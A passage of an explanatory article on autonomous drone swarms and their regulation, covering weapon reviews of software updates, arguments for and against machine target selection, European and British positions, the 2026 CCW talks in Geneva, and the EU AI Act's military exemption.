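Article 36 of the protocol requires governments to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. This is fairly straightforward for a shell, which stays the same after the review. But Scaleout offers software that can send updated recognition models to whole swarms "without manual intervention". Its system can also combine what different units have learned, so that when one battalion sees a new camouflage pattern, the software of all the others improves.

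Software updates are useful against an enemy who keeps changing camouflage, but the drones may soon be running software the reviewers never tested. An update that trains the drones to find tanks under white nets might also make them flag snow-covered delivery vans. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 10 percent, the civilian share in the example would rise from 35 to 52 percent.

An army could require every update to pass standard tests and get a named officer's approval before it reaches an armed drone. The army would also have to keep adding new pictures to the tests, since an old set would not include the camouflage that prompted the update. This would slow updates, perhaps from hours to days. The delay seems acceptable for an armed drone, but the checks seem less necessary for one that only takes pictures.

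### The case for letting machines choose

The main military argument for autonomy is that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A person can choose a parked aircraft or a fuel depot as a target before the link fails. But a mobile missile launcher may stay hidden until shortly before it fires and then drive off, so nobody can approve the strike in advance, and jamming may prevent anyone from approving it later. The army then has to let the launcher go or let the drone choose. Two of the three target types in Scaleout's account, the launcher and the radar vehicle, pose this problem.

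The other argument is that autonomy may improve precision. The roboticist Ronald Arkin points out that a drone can accept more risk before firing and does not panic or seek revenge. It may also replace a weapon that is worse for civilians, such as an artillery barrage on the whole wood where a launcher is hidden. These are good reasons not to assume that a human decision always protects civilians better.

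But the argument about precision needs evidence from places where civilians are present. Scaleout reports that its software located targets to within 1 or 2 meters. A drone can locate a delivery van that precisely and still misidentify it. The company does not say whether civilian vehicles were on the range or how often the software flagged the wrong object. InternetUA also points out that a malfunctioning drone is a bigger problem without a link, because nobody can correct it.

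### Where the Red Cross and European governments draw the line

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. It would also restrict their use to situations without civilians.

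The Swedish test would probably satisfy most of the ICRC's proposed rules, since the target was a military vehicle, people had set the limits and a pilot could step in. Armies say they need autonomy most when drones are jammed, but the rules would be hardest to meet then, because nobody could supervise a drone or switch it off.

France and Germany support a ban on lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulation of other autonomous weapons. They proposed this approach with five other European countries in 2022. France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions.

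How much this approach would forbid depends on what "completely" means. Few armies want a weapon that no commander can control, so a ban limited to such weapons would affect them little. A drone that chooses its target from the vehicles in an area set by an officer still operates under a chain of command. The rules for drones of this kind would matter much more for European swarms than the ban would.

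Britain took a looser position in its 2022 policy on military AI. It opposes weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" but does not require a person to approve every strike, and it has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. This allows different rules for a ship defending itself against missiles and a swarm over a town. But the government decides how much involvement is enough, and outsiders have little basis for judging that decision.

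Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control and bans autonomous weapons that target people. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, argues that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already deploying the technology. The campaigners and Britain mainly disagree about whether the existing duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm are specific enough when the person performing them does so hours before the strike and has never seen the target.

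### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose five protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to agree on the "elements of an instrument" but left open whether it would be binding, according to the UN mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

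The Netherlands chaired the expert group and drafted a text, which it revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, and the group agreed on its set of elements.

Two proposals for AI weapons treaty talks followed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

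#### One night in Geneva

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, 98 countries supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members. But decisions require consensus, so any one member can block them.

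Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
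4. At around 2:00 on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The conference then decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. Løvold, who favors a treaty and writes for a Lex International newsletter, blames both Russia and the United States. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent, and likewise reports that the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

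The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the long argument over it made it seem. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, while the new CCW mandate mentions only "an instrument", which could be a declaration. The consensus rule also gives Russia and the United States another chance to block a protocol in 2028.

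The delegates also disagreed about what the instrument should do. One version of the text would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Even clarification could help with swarms if it settled, for example, whether approving an area and a target type counts as sufficient human judgment, but not if it only repeated the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

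Even on schedule, the instrument would come after the German brigade in Lithuania is due to have its reconnaissance and strike system in 2027. Governments that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and would probably hesitate to give up a weapon that Russia was free to use.

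### The gap in the EU's AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. According to the law's preamble, defense is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The international rules that currently apply to target selection by autonomous weapons are general ones from 1977. Talks on specific rules are under way but may not produce any.

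The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a company that makes both military and civilian products may have to follow the Act for some of them. If a police force bought a drone maker's recognition software to search for suspects, the Act would apply to that use, but not to an army's use of the same software to choose targets for a swarm.
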